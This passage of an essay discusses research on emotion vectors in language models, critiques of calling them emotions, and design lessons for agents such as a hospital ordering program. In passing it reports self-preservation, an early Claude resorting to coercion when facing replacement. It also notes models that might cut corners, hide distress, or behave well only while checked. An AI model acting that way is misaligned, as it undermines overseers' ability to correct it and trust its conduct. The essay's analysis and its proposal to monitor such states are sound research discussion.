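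The experiments show that the vectors influence the model's behaviour, though other processes in the model must contribute too. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people with an emotion and produced by internal representations of that emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. They found no lasting emotional state, as the vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The model uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and characters in a story.

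### Are these emotions?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the emotion psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) say they think "functional emotions" claims too much. They hold that emotions have two functions, interpreting situations and reorganising how a creature deals with them. When a person is frightened, her attention narrows, she decides faster and she becomes readier to flee, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross say that Claude's vectors alter what it writes, as any other feature of the context would, without any such reorganisation. Their objection does not rest on the lack of a body or of conscious feeling.

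They are less convincing on the first function. They argue that a consistent vector for fear looks unlike human fear, which varies in the brain from one instance to the next. But averaging 1,200 stories would produce one direction even if the activity varied greatly between stories, so the vector does not show that the model handles fear uniformly.

Goldenberg and Gross's point about reorganisation is stronger, although Sofroniew and colleagues did not set out to measure it. They infer that reorganisation is absent partly because the model's structure is fixed, with every word going through the same sequence of calculations. Even within that structure, though, the weight the model gives to earlier parts of a text depends on their content, and it can write more or less reasoning before it answers. Researchers could therefore test whether a stronger "afraid" vector narrows the range of text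 the model draws on or shortens its reasoning, and whether the change persists. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept such evidence.

Aristotle, like Plutarch, distinguished people who do right willingly from people who must restrain a contrary desire, though the two may behave identically on a given day. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues that tests of an AI model's answers likewise cannot show whether its good behaviour comes from a settled disposition or from habits that hold only while someone is checking.

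In Zare's account, an agent must meet three conditions to have a character. Some of its internal conditions must matter to its continued working, as a falling battery does to a robot. Its past must change how it evaluates things, not just be available as a record to look up. And it must have a lasting model of itself that ties its history to its values. Zare thinks current language models have a limited kind of functional emotion but not character.

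In one test Zare proposes, researchers would push an agent's internal activity away from its normal pattern for some time, then stop and check whether it returns. They would also have to test a system that behaves equally well under evaluation but acquired that behaviour another way, because otherwise a return to normal would prove little. Zare concedes that an agent's character could be both stable and vicious. Deciding whether the behaviour it returns to is good requires a moral judgement, which measurements of its activity cannot supply.

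### What an artificial agent needs

Most research on emotion in machines is about recognising or expressing emotions. A machine could do both perfectly and still make decisions as badly as Elliot did. Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence*, reviewed 298 studies and found that 32 percent were about recognising emotions, 30 percent were about expressing them, and only 25 percent were about how emotions arise in an agent and affect its learning and decisions.

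A program that orders supplies for a hospital must be able to drop a routine order when a drug recall arrives, which is the kind of interruption Simon described. It must also pick out the few facts that bear on the recall, the job that de Sousa gave to emotion. It needs stored values for routine choices, a way to plan when circumstances change, a way to track whether its plan is working, and a rule for when to stop looking for a better one. The calculating part of the program cannot do all this alone. But as far as anyone knows, the program can do it without feeling anything, so these functions do not require emotions in the full sense.

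The designer need not copy how people do these jobs. When a supplier fails, the program can update the stored value at once instead of waiting for five bad deliveries, and it can check from time to time whether a supplier it dropped has improved. A dispute with one supplier need not affect how the program treats the next, whereas a football result can affect a judge's rulings. The program can also record what set off each alarm so that staff can check the reason. The fire commander could not have given a reason at the time.

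A system that learned from human writing may lack these advantages, because it may also have learned human failings. If the "desperate" vector grows stronger as a task keeps failing, a language model that has met one obstacle may be more likely to cut corners on the next. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring such vectors during use and calling in a person when one becomes extreme. They warn against training a model simply to show no distress, since it might learn to hide the state while keeping its effects. Maroney had a similar worry about judges who must appear to feel nothing.

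Zare's first condition creates a harder choice, because an agent with a stake in its own survival might take dangers more seriously but would also have a motive to resist being replaced. The early version of Claude turned to coercion when it faced replacement. Zare accepts that a self-preserving system can be dangerous. For the hospital program, at least, the designer can avoid the problem by tying the alarms to the patients' needs, so that the program treats an insulin shortage as urgent but not its own shutdown.
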